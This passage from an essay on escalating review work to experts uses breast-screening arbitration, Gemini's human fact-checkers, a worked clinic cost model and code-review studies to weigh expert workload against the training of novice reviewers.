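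Breast screening already has a similar system. Readers must meet common minimum standards, and when two of them disagree about a woman's images, a third reader or a small panel decides, according to the NHS's *Arbitration guidance*. This has an advantage over relying on readers to ask for help, because a reader who does not realise she needs it may still disagree with a colleague who knows better, and the system fails only when both make the same mistake.

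Google reportedly moved in the opposite direction in December 2024. According to Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, GlobalLogic's raters could previously skip questions that needed expertise they did not have. They then learned that they should instead rate the parts they understood and add a note about their lack of knowledge. One rater objected that skipping was meant to increase accuracy "by giving it to someone better". Google replied that raters also judge style and format, and that their ratings do not directly affect its algorithms. A rater without medical training can judge the format of a medical answer, but unless somebody acts on the note, nobody has checked whether the answer is right.

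The mixed rule gives able reviewers a reason to hide their ability. In the best split, Ana checks 149 letters a day and someone like Chloe checks about 15, yet each earns $480. If Ana pretended to be slower, she would have an easier day for the same pay. Threatening to discipline her for falling below a higher personal benchmark would give her even more reason to pretend. Paying her more would work better, and the clinic could afford it. Without her, having reviewers like Chloe check everything would cost about $10,440 a day, so she saves the clinic $4,320 after her own pay. A bonus for high scores on seeded errors would reward her for showing her ability, since she cannot fake a high score.

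Escalation can also overload the experts. In the single-reviewer example, Chloe saved the clinic up to $42 by passing a letter to Ana. In the team, that saving disappears because Ana's 3.2 minutes are worth $32.19 and the errors she misses cost another $20. The total is $52.19, exactly what it costs for Chloe to check the letter herself. Chloe should therefore escalate only letters on which she is much worse than usual compared with Ana. The clinic could keep an hour of Ana's day free for these, enough for about 18 letters, or roughly a quarter of those the other reviewers would then handle.

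Software companies already rely heavily on a few experts. *Factoring Expertise, Workload, and Turnover into Code Review Recommendation* (2023) found that the busiest 20 per cent of reviewers did 80 per cent of the reviews. A program that took workload into account when recommending reviewers could have reduced that share to 68 per cent without losing expertise. In practice, Microsoft shortened its reviews by taking workload into account, but Ericsson abandoned a similar experiment, according to *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation* (2023).

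AI has probably increased reviewers' workload. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), developers reported that AI-written code had brought them more reviewing and fatigue. One said that colleagues kept asking, "When do I do my own work?" A duty to escalate adds to this workload unless the employer sets aside time for it.

Amazon's reported plans for reviewing AI-assisted code changes attracted attention in March 2026. *'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026) relays a *Financial Times* report that, after several outages, Amazon would require senior engineers to approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. Amazon denied that it required this, and said that only one of the incidents involved AI and none involved AI-written code. A rule like the one reported would be simple to enforce, but it would send senior engineers easy changes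 along with difficult ones. Escalating changes according to their difficulty would use senior engineers' time better.

Employers can also make it hard to ask for help. Fraizer reports that GlobalLogic forbade content moderators from asking each other too many questions while expecting 97 per cent accuracy. Under the mixed rule, it would be unfair to blame a moderator for failing to escalate in those conditions.

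Novices may never learn if the clinic always sends difficult letters to someone else. Someone like Chloe, who checks 15 letters a day, sees a faulty one about every three days, and often nobody tells her if she misses the fault. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) describes a persistent conflict between choosing experts, who find more defects, and choosing novices, who learn from reviewing. AI seems to be making this worse. In *Level Up!*, 62 per cent of developers agreed that code review had become less of an opportunity for mentoring, and 19 per cent disagreed.

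The clinic could have novices check some difficult letters that Ana also checks, and then show them what they missed. The Royal College of Radiologists recommends something similar, since cancers that only one reader spotted are often subtle and useful for everyone to study. Suppose Ana spends half an hour a day for 60 days teaching one reviewer, who becomes twice as fast. This costs $19,800, counting Ana's time at its shadow price and the learner's pay. The faster reviewer then saves the clinic $480 a day, so the clinic recovers the cost in about 41 working days.

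If reviewers usually leave before their training pays for itself, the clinic that trained them would lose money and its competitors would get the benefit, so an outside body may have to require the training. *Implementing remote image reading in the NHS breast screening programme* requires readers to attend update training, and it allows a service to read images for another only if all its own readers still meet their annual minimum number of images.
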